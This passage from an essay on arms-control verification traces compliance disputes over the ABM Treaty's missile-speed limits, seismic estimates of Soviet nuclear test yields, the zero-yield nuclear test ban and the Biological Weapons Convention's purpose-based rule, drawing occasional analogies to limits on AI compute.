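The commission had less success with the SS-19, a Soviet missile much larger than the one it replaced. The United States had announced in 1972 that it would treat any such missile as "heavy", a category the Interim Agreement restricted. The Soviet delegation had refused to agree, and the Soviet Union deployed the missile. American officials raised the matter in 1975, then moved it to the SALT II treaty negotiations, where the two sides agreed to distinguish light from heavy missiles by weight.

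Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the American concern. His account holds for the SA-5 radar and the silos, but not for the SS-19, which the Soviet Union kept. The commission could not judge a dispute or compel either side. It worked best when the accused government could easily stop an activity, alter an object or provide more information. A similar approach worked in the late 1980s, when the United States objected to parts of dismantled ABM radars at Gomel, in Soviet Belarus. The Soviet Union let Americans inspect the parts and then destroyed them. The Krasnoyarsk radar was harder to remedy because it was a huge, expensive building in the wrong place.

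Buchheim thought privacy had helped. He said Soviet officials would tolerate blunt language, including the word "cheating", in a closed room but resented it in public. Privacy also had a drawback at home. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that Americans heard specific charges of Soviet cheating but only general assurances in reply, and were more inclined to believe the charges.

### Where does a strategic missile begin?

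The 1978 statement barred testing interceptors against targets that flew like strategic missiles, but the two sides had not agreed on the boundary between tactical and strategic trajectories.

Physics sets a minimum speed for each range. Suppose a missile starts at full speed from the surface of a round, airless, non-rotating Earth, and takes the most efficient path to a target at distance d along the ground. Its launch speed v is then given by

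v² = (2GM/R) × s/(1 + s), where s = sin(d/2R).

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass, R is its radius of 6,371 kilometres, and the angle d/2R is in radians. The square root of 2GM/R is the Earth's escape speed, 11.2 kilometres a second. For a range of 1,400 kilometres, d/2R and s are both about 0.110, so s/(1 + s) is 0.099. Multiplying the square root of 0.099 by 11.2 gives a speed of 3.5 kilometres a second. The greatest height on the same path is (R/2) × (s + c − 1), where c = cos(d/2R).

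| Range | Example or significance | Minimum speed | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 km | Soviet SS-12, a short-range missile | 2.9 km/s | 220 km |
| 1,400 km | Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile | 3.5 km/s | 330 km |
| 3,500 km | Chinese CSS-2 | 5.2 km/s | 740 km |
| 5,500 km | Shortest land-based missile that counted as strategic in 1972 | 6.1 km/s | 1,040 km |
| 10,000 km | An intercontinental missile | 7.2 km/s | 1,320 km |

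Real missiles' peak speeds differ slightly from the calculated values, partly because missiles reach full speed above the ground. The Congressional Research Service gives similar reported peak speeds, around 5 kilometres a second for the CSS-2 and at least 7 for modern strategic missiles.

Missile speeds rise smoothly with range, so the line between strategic and other missiles had to come from a political choice. In 1972 the parties had set 5,500 kilometres as the threshold for land-based strategic missiles, because that was the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. But a submarine can approach the coast, so its missiles can be strategic at a much shorter range. The Interim Agreement covered submarines carrying the SS-N-5, which had a range of only 1,400 kilometres. If that missile set the minimum, any defence tested against a target faster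 than about 3.5 kilometres a second could fall under the ABM Treaty.

The Pentagon also had an informal rule. John Foster, its director of research and engineering, told the Senate in 1972 that a test outside the treaty should involve a target no faster than 2 kilometres a second and an interception no higher than 40 kilometres. His guidance to military contractors gave the speed as 2 to 4 kilometres a second, which by the formula corresponds to ranges from about 420 to 1,900 kilometres. The Soviet Union never agreed to these figures, which later became known as the "Foster Box". A test that exceeded them was not illegal but required a closer review.

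The parties had also not settled how capable an air-defence system could be against strategic missiles. American officials in the 1980s suspected that the Soviet SA-12 might be able to stop some of them, although the fastest target in its reported tests was the SS-12, which had a range of 900 kilometres. They acknowledged that almost any air-defence missile had some such ability, and that the treaty banned only a militarily meaningful amount. The parties had no agreed measure of that amount, so each government could decide for itself what was meaningful.

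### The 1997 agreements

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and the American Patriot system had limited success against them. The United States then stepped up work on theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies within a region. Russia now feared that permitted American defences could stop its strategic missiles, much as the United States had feared that an upgraded SA-5 could stop American ones.

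A limit of 1,400 kilometres on the range of target missiles no longer suited the United States. The United States and Russia had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while China had the CSS-2, which could travel 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the CSS-2 would have exceeded the limit even if it never engaged a modern strategic missile. In talks that began in late 1993, American negotiators proposed to classify an interceptor as an ABM only if it had demonstrated the ability to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second.

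Russia proposed limiting the target's speed to 3 kilometres a second, the speed of a missile with a range of roughly 1,000 kilometres, and wanted the same limit on the interceptor's speed. The Russians objected to the word "demonstrated" because an interceptor might be able to stop strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. The Americans objected to the limit on interceptor speed because it would have ruled out naval designs that reached 4 to 4.8 kilometres a second, though it would have allowed the army's planned interceptor, THAAD, with a reported speed of 2.8.

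Both proposals used measurable speeds, but they dealt with different risks. The American proposal relied on tests that Russia could observe, so an untested capability might still exist. Russia's proposal reduced that risk by restricting the hardware, but also excluded some defences that the United States wanted for legitimate regional use.

The negotiators eventually used an interceptor speed of 3 kilometres a second to decide which of two agreed statements applied. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed both on 26 September 1997. Under the first, a defence with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second complied automatically if its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres.

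The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to faster interceptors. Meeting them did not guarantee compliance, because each country still had to judge its own system against the treaty and the secret definition of 1978. The United States had already decided that its faster naval system, Navy Theater Wide, complied. Other parties could raise concerns in the commission. The Clinton administration said this gave Russia no veto, but some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system.

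In other provisions, the drafters tried to prevent disputes. A missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches if a party had developed or declared it as one, or had tested it even once against a ballistic target, so a government could not escape the rules by relabelling a missile. The drafters also specified that speeds be measured relative to the rotating Earth. Otherwise, the direction and place of launch could have changed the figure by up to almost half a kilometre a second.

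The second statement banned space-based interceptors outright to prevent "ambiguous situations". A strategic missile spends longer above the atmosphere than a theatre missile, so an interceptor in orbit has more time to reach it. Any space-based weapon that could stop a theatre missile could therefore also stop a strategic one, and no test limit would have separated the two uses.

Russia had also wanted limits on the number and location of theatre defences, but it obtained a general promise that they would not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic forces, along with exchanges of information and notice of tests. Each government also issued a statement of its plans, which it would update every year. The United States said it had no plans for sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 kilometres a second, but it could change that statement.

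These compromises left part of the dispute unresolved. According to the Arms Control Association's report on the signing, *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*, Russian foreign minister Yevgeny Primakov said that the parties would have to return to the subject as technology developed, while a senior American official said that the agreements settled the right to proceed with current American programmes. Both could be right, because the agreements settled the question clearly for the slower systems but only partially for faster designs.

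### Did the limits weaken permitted defences?

Spring (1998), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* that the limits would make faster theatre defences less capable and more expensive. He also said that the first statement would deny American forces a potentially powerful defence against missiles like Iraq's Scuds, and objected that the original treaty had placed no such restrictions on theatre defences.

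The administration replied that all six of its main theatre programmes could continue. Five used interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, and none of the six needed a test target beyond the limits. This answers the point about Scuds, which were much slower than the limit of 5 kilometres a second for test targets. The administration also pointed out that the 1972 treaty had always restricted theatre defences by forbidding the parties to give them ABM capabilities or test them in an ABM mode.

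Another critic, Representative Curt Weldon, warned that American officials might "dumb down" new systems to avoid long compliance disputes with Russia. The annual statements could have had the same effect if the government skipped a useful test to avoid announcing a change of plan. The administration's list of permitted programmes did not fully answer this objection, which concerned future designs. But the agreements reduced the pressure on slower systems, because engineers who stayed within the published figures no longer had to satisfy the vaguer 1978 definition.

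Some supporters of arms control thought the limits were too loose, because an interceptor tested against a target at 5 kilometres a second might still work against one at 7. If an interceptor travelling at 3 kilometres a second meets these targets head-on, the closing speeds are 8 and 10 kilometres a second, a difference of only a quarter. The interceptor would do worse against the faster target, which leaves less time to react and shrinks the area that the system can defend. These critics also disliked the phrase "realistic threat" because it encouraged each government to compare whole forces, whereas the treaty forbade giving even one interceptor the capability to stop one strategic missile.

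### Withdrawal in 2002

The agreed statements never took effect. They depended on a separate memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors as parties to the ABM Treaty, and many Republican senators opposed that memorandum. Senator Jon Kyl suggested that the treaty would become void if the Senate rejected the memorandum, but the administration disagreed. President Clinton planned to submit the whole package to the Senate once Russia approved START II, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament approved it in April 2000, but according to the Arms Control Association, the Senate never received the memorandum. Efforts to bring the package into force ended after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

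Ambiguity does not explain that decision well. President George W. Bush wanted defences for the United States itself, and Article I of the treaty explicitly banned a nationwide defence. The 1997 agreements would not have helped him, since they dealt only with theatre defences. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2000, before Bush took office, that some members of Congress already wanted whatever defences the country needed against China, North Korea and others, even if that meant abandoning the treaty.

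Unclear rules may have added to the frustration, since they had left the Pentagon's reviewers unsure whether the tests planned in 2001 were legal. But a ruling that every test was legal would only have delayed the conflict until the United States was ready to deploy a nationwide system. Bush also did not need an ambiguous Russian activity as a pretext for leaving the treaty, because it had a withdrawal clause.

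## Nuclear tests near the permitted yield, 1974–2026

The main rule of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was clearer than anything in the ABM Treaty. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT or roughly ten Hiroshima bombs. The limit was a plain number, as proposed limits on training compute would be. The two governments still argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded it, because each had to estimate the other's yields from a distance.

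In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the delegations left the limit blank in the draft treaty for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to settle at their Moscow summit. The two leaders signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. Neither country ratified it for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit. An accompanying understanding allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly.

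### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists correct the size of the waves for distance and express it as a magnitude, on a scale where each whole unit means waves ten times larger. They then estimate the yield from a relation of the form

m = a + b × log Y,

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. American seismologists had many such explosions to work with in Nevada, but the Soviet Union had published very few of its yields.

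The usual magnitude measures P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give two published relations for P waves, one for each country's main test site:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tested a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada relation would subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81 to get 2.67, which corresponds to a yield of about 465 kilotons. A legal test would then appear to exceed three times the limit. Conversely, an analyst who applied the Semipalatinsk relation to a 150-kiloton test in Nevada would estimate its yield at about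 44 kilotons.

The constants differ because the rock deep beneath the two sites differs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* (1988), the opening chapter of a study for the US Congress, explains that Nevada lies in a geologically young region above unusually hot and possibly part-molten rock, which absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them well. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude between equal explosions the "bias".

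Soviet negotiators had pointed to this difference as early as 1960, when they said that a chemical explosion of 660 tonnes had produced the same seismic signal as a nuclear explosion of 5 kilotons in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this because they had given no supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues point out that the bias makes the Soviet statement understandable.

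### The charge of a "likely violation"

In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. A secret White House directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), upheld this finding, calling "a number of tests" "a likely violation", but acknowledged ambiguities in the pattern of testing and uncertainties in verification. The same directive found that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, without the word "likely". Some opponents of the treaty were less careful about the tests, such as the Heritage Foundation, whose *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published two months after the first finding, referred simply to Soviet violations.

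The suspicion arose because the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk increased from 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 to 6.2 in later years (Evernden and Marsh, 1987, *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*). The increase could have meant that Soviet designers had begun to ignore the limit, or that the Soviet Union had moved its larger permitted tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, where all its large tests before 1976 had taken place.

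Whether a magnitude of 6.2 exceeded the limit depended on the bias. According to Evernden and Marsh, Defense Department studies had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, but the government did not accept it until 1977. They write that it then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence already supported at least 0.4. The table applies their formula for large explosions, log Y = 1.25 × (m − bias) − 4.95, to a magnitude of 6.2.

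| Assumed bias | Basis | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula without correction | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | Government correction of 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Low estimate for Semipalatinsk | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Semipalatinsk | 175 kilotons |

Even the largest correction leaves the estimate above 150 kilotons, as Evernden and Marsh acknowledged. They calculated that the five largest recent tests had yields of 155 to 195 kilotons, but thought small errors in the constants were a more likely explanation than cheating. This is plausible, because changing the bias by only another 0.05 would reduce an estimate of 175 kilotons to 150. They also argued that Soviet designers had nothing to gain from the extra 25 kilotons, which is harder to establish from outside.

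Their case for a large bias also drew on surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. P-wave travel times gave a separate estimate of 0.45 for the bias at Semipalatinsk. Intelligence on Soviet missiles also supported a higher correction. The CIA used non-seismic evidence to estimate that the warheads on several new missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a bias of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known purpose. A bias of 0.35 lowered the estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons.

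The two sides of the American debate also disagreed about the remaining uncertainty. The State Department described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. By the usual convention, this meant that for an estimate of 150 kilotons, the true yield would be between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. Most seismologists thought that newer methods, which combined different kinds of waves, could reduce the factor to about 1.5, or 100 to 225 kilotons. If three methods each have an independent error of a factor of two, their average has an error of 2 to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5. With test explosions of known yield to calibrate the Soviet site, these seismologists expected a factor of 1.3, or 115 to 195 kilotons.

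The Soviet Union could not rely on a large uncertainty to hide cheating, because it could not predict how the error would affect any one test. If it tested repeatedly at 200 kilotons while American estimates were accurate to a factor of two, each test would have about one chance in eight of appearing to exceed 300 kilotons, assuming the errors were independent and spread evenly around the true yield on a logarithmic scale. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such reading would be about 74 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if every test was exactly at the limit. A systematic bias, by contrast, shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more tests make a false pattern look more convincing.

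The whole record of tests was better evidence about compliance than any one explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. If a country often tests at exactly 150 kilotons, errors in the estimates should make about half of those tests appear slightly too large.

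Statistical studies of the Soviet tests, including work at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a pattern consistent with compliance. Livermore designs American nuclear weapons, so it had no obvious interest in excusing the Soviet Union. The findings leave little support for the charge of a likely violation, though they do not prove that every test was legal.

To help each side estimate the other's yields, the treaty's protocol required them to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Many experts also doubted the value of the data, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's declared yields.

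### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests at the test site, with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the near end outward, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the intact part shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock. The method is called hydrodynamic because rock behaves like a fluid in the early phase of the explosion.

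The administration put CORRTEX's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons. Supporters of seismic monitoring replied that their method could be as accurate once someone had calibrated the Soviet site, and would not require foreign technicians at every test. CORRTEX also could not detect a secret explosion elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that CORRTEX could supply reliable yields for a few explosions while seismometers monitored the rest.

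In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists take hydrodynamic measurements close to one nuclear explosion at its test site. The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada in August 1988 and reportedly had a yield near 150 kilotons. The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismologists recorded both explosions from afar and could compare their yield estimates with the on-site measurements.

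In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined P-wave and surface-wave measurements to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site results. Their calibration curves predated the experiment, so they had not adjusted their method to match the on-site results. They concluded that this close match supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance.

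The seismic estimate still had a considerable margin of error, which Sykes and Ekstrom gave as a factor of 1.28 at the 68 per cent confidence level, or about 1.6 at the 95 per cent level that other seismologists used. The experiment was more useful for determining the bias. If the true bias was 0.45, the government's 1977 correction would have made a 113-kiloton explosion look like one of about 230 kilotons.

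Calibration also let analysts reinterpret old recordings from the same site, so a government that had cheated would have had good reason to refuse the experiment. Soviet consent was therefore some evidence of compliance.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, new protocols in June 1990 provided for hydrodynamic measurements, exchanges of data, and seismic monitoring of every test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Center credits the joint experiment's success with bringing about ratification. Much of the scientific case had been available for a decade, so better relations between the two countries probably helped too. But the experiment directly addressed the Senate's objection, and governments could one day jointly test ways of monitoring AI chips to address similar objections.

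### What counts as zero?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits any nuclear explosion, however small. By September 2026 it had 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it had not entered into force. The United States and China, whose ratification it requires, have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The largest nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoriums on testing since the 1990s.

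The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Suppose each generation contains k times as many splitting atoms as the one before. If k is 0.9, a reaction that starts with one splitting atom dies out after ten have split, on average. If k is 1.1, the number of atoms splitting in each generation grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 generations.

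Under this standard, scientists may use chemical explosives to compress plutonium as long as k stays below 1. These "subcritical" experiments help them check ageing weapons. A "hydronuclear" experiment briefly takes k above 1, so it is forbidden even if it releases less nuclear energy than a few kilograms of TNT. The American government also treats laser fusion of tiny fuel pellets as permitted, although the fusion releases nuclear energy.

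The line at k = 1 is exact, but a distant observer cannot tell which side of it an experiment falls on. Both kinds of plutonium experiment can take place in the same tunnels, with similar explosives and cables. The monitoring network of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, has a detection limit of about 500 tonnes of TNT, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). That is 100,000 times the yield of a hydronuclear experiment that releases the equivalent of five kilograms of TNT.

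American officials have accused both Russia and China of violating the zero-yield standard. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not keeping to it, but he gave no public evidence of a particular test. Russia denied the charge. In April 2020 the State Department reported that China might have conducted low-yield tests.

The charge against China became more specific in February 2026, when the American official Thomas DiNanno alleged that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that his colleague Christopher Yeaw then said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's main test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

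In a second statement, Floyd (2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said they were far below the level at which the network could identify a nuclear test. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a single explosion well, although seismologists can misplace such faint events by a wide margin. His organisation said these data alone could not establish the cause. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test.

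The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no conclusive evidence for or against the charge in satellite images either (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*).

Even if the event was an explosion, its yield is very uncertain, because a country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call "decoupling". The cavity spreads the pressure over a wide area of rock, which weakens the seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling could make the signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies, but only 7 to 10 times smaller at high ones.

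Khalturin and colleagues give a formula for the largest magnitude that an explosion in hard rock should produce: 2.45 + 0.73 × log Y, with Y in tonnes. By this formula, an explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have had a yield of at least 3 tonnes if it was not set off in a cavity, about 60 tonnes if a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, and about 870 tonnes if a cavity weakened it seventyfold. These figures are a rough guide, since conditions at Lop Nur may differ. They vary by a factor of nearly 300, compared with a factor of less than four for the disputed Soviet yields of the 1980s between the lowest and highest corrections for bias.

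China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. DiNanno had given some grounds for this suspicion by raising the alleged Chinese tests immediately after mentioning President Trump's announcement about renewed American testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Kommersant reports that Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force, but none of this shows what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

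The United States has since tried to improve its measurements. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the charge against China. Such work could help analysts recognise a muffled explosion, but would not help much with experiments with yields of a few kilograms.

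Inspectors could look for radioactive traces on the ground, but the treaty allows compulsory inspections only after it enters into force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

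## Biodefence research and the weapons ban, 1975–2026

The main rule of the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, depends on why a government holds a germ, whereas the nuclear test treaties gave governments a quantity to measure. Almost every state has accepted the rule. *Biological weapons and security threats*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported 188 parties to the convention in 2024, and Comoros joined in February 2025.

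### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the convention (reprinted by the National Academies) forbids parties to develop, produce, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines, and protective work includes masks and detectors.

This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of daily reports on the convention's meetings, explains it as a ban on everything relevant unless a party holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Botulinum toxin, for example, is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors use tiny amounts to treat muscle spasms. A clinic's supply is legal, but the rule would ban a stockpile thousands of times larger than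 hospitals could use, or a clinic-sized supply that an army kept for assassinations.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers germs that nobody has yet discovered or made. The negotiators could have listed the forbidden germs, and inspectors would have found a list easier to apply, but a weapons designer could have chosen something that was not on it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a meeting in August 2026 at which the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, pointed to reports of AI being used to design viruses unknown in nature. The ban covers such viruses without amendment.

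The disadvantage of such a broad rule is that compliance often depends on intent. A large quantity is sometimes enough to show a violation, because no vaccine programme needs tonnes of a germ. But research needs very little, and a small sample looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it. Article I bans development but does not mention research, and the parties have never agreed where one ends and the other begins. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk observed that only intent distinguished offensive from defensive research, which both encouraged abuse and made it hard to detect. Thomas Dashiell, a Pentagon official involved in expanding American biodefence, replied that writing a better definition would be extremely difficult.

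The second paragraph of Article I bans any weapon or delivery device "designed" to spread germs or toxins in war or for other hostile purposes. It has no exemption for protective work, perhaps because the drafters did not expect anyone to need a germ weapon for protection.

### Three secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that had begun under President Clinton. The Bush administration intended to expand the work. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, identified the agency behind each project.

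| Project | Agency | Activity | Stated defensive aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency | Built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet | Learn how dangerous the weapon was |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small plant from ordinary commercial equipment and made harmless substitutes for a germ | Find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed |
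| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to reproduce a modified germ that Russian scientists had made | Check whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would still work |

In each case an agency wanted to learn what an enemy could do by doing part of it, an approach called threat assessment. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes this work as less credibly defensive than detectors, air filters and medical training, which are plainly defensive. It also describes a wide grey area between permitted and forbidden work.

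The government argued that the work was legal because its purpose was defensive. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said that the defensive effort was "fully in accordance" with the convention. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke added that agencies had consulted extensively on the work. Intelligence officials said the CIA had feared that the Soviet bomblet was for sale and had built a model only after failing to buy one. The model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

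This defence is strongest for Bacchus, because the plant made no dangerous germ. It is also good for Jefferson, because testing a vaccine is prophylactic work and would have needed only a small amount of the germ. But the same reasoning could justify making almost any new germ, on the grounds that an enemy might make it first. Jefferson was more limited, since Russian scientists had already made the germ.

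Clear Vision was the hardest to defend, because it fell under the paragraph on weapons, which does not exempt protective work. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether it was legal because they read the word "designed" differently. If the word refers to the builder's purpose, the CIA's model was legal, because the agency wanted to study the bomblet, not attack anyone with it. If it refers to the object, a copy of a weapon has the same design as the original, and removing the fuse makes less difference.

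If a device's legality depends on its builder's purpose, any government can build a germ bomb and call it a study, but if it depends on the object itself, a government could not even keep a captured bomblet to help its engineers design a detector. The missing parts gave the CIA a reasonable but not conclusive argument. SIPRI also questioned the legality of the secret projects in its review of 2001.

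James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, raised a similar objection with two co-authors in 2004. They argued that threat assessment planned for a new national biodefence centre might amount to developing weapons, and that other governments would certainly see it that way. The second point holds however a court would read Article I, because a foreign intelligence service that learned of a secret germ bomblet would have had to guess its purpose, and the cautious guess would have been a weapons programme.

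Secrecy made that guess more likely. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their laboratories and, later, their biodefence programmes. The United States had not mentioned the three projects in its declarations. American officials have since treated similar omissions as a warning sign. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) raises concerns about Chinese military research on marine toxins and notes that China's declarations leave out such work. By that standard, other governments had good reason to be concerned about the American projects in 2001.

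American allies said little in public about the disclosure. According to the Acronym Institute, they said privately that they would have protested openly if the attacks of 11 September had not happened a week later.

### The failed protocol

When the newspaper report appeared, the United States had just rejected a system that might have required it to declare such work. The parties had set up the Ad Hoc Group in September 1994 to develop ways of checking compliance. It began negotiating a text in July 1997, and in April 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the main elements of the compromise. Governments would have declared the biodefence and biotechnology sites that they could most easily convert to weapons work. Other parties could have asked questions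 about the declarations, and inspectors could have visited a site to clarify an answer. Inspectors would also have visited randomly chosen declared sites.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said further drafting could not fix it. He argued that the text would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

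A visit to a biodefence laboratory could show an enemy which diseases a country could not yet treat or detect. Drug companies worried that a competitor could copy their strains and production methods after a short look or from a small sample. The draft let the host government restrict what visitors saw, for example by covering equipment, but a government could use the same restrictions to hide a weapons programme.

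Mahley's criticisms of the draft, that it was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive to accept, could both be true, although supporters could point to an apparent contradiction. A visitor might learn valuable details of a company's fermenter without discovering what it had grown the previous month. The criticisms were a less convincing reason to abandon negotiations altogether, because many American allies also had biodefence programmes and drug companies to protect and were willing to continue.

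After the September disclosures, reporters asked Clarke whether the secrecy of the projects had influenced the rejection. She replied "Absolutely not", but added that the protocol's main problem was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense". She thus denied that the government was protecting these particular projects, but confirmed that it wanted to protect biodefence in general. According to the Acronym Institute, officials had known since May that the newspaper article was coming, although it appeared only after the rejection, but this order of events does not prove that Clarke was wrong.

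At a review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other parties objected, and the conference adjourned for a year without agreement. Later meetings focused on laboratory security, disease surveillance and similar subjects, and verification stayed off the formal agenda for about two decades.

### Russian charges about Georgia and Ukraine

After the Soviet Union broke up, the Pentagon paid to secure germ collections and improve laboratories in several of its former republics, at first including Russia. The Pentagon wanted to stop others from buying dangerous germs or hiring unemployed weapons scientists, and later to detect outbreaks early. Because the money came from a defence ministry, a laboratory that received it could look like part of an American military programme.

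Georgia's Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi that opened in 2011, was an early target of Russian complaints. The United States had paid for the building, and American army researchers worked there. In 2018 Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, released documents about patients who had died during drug treatment. Russia's Defence Ministry suggested that the treatment might have been a cover for weapons tests. Georgian officials answered that the patients had received an approved medicine in a national campaign against hepatitis C, and that some people in the campaign were already very ill.

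In November 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to the centre. Specialists from 17 countries spent two days there and reported that the staff had been open about their work. Russia declined to take part, turning down a chance to test its own accusation. An announced visit could not, however, establish everything that had happened in the building in earlier years.

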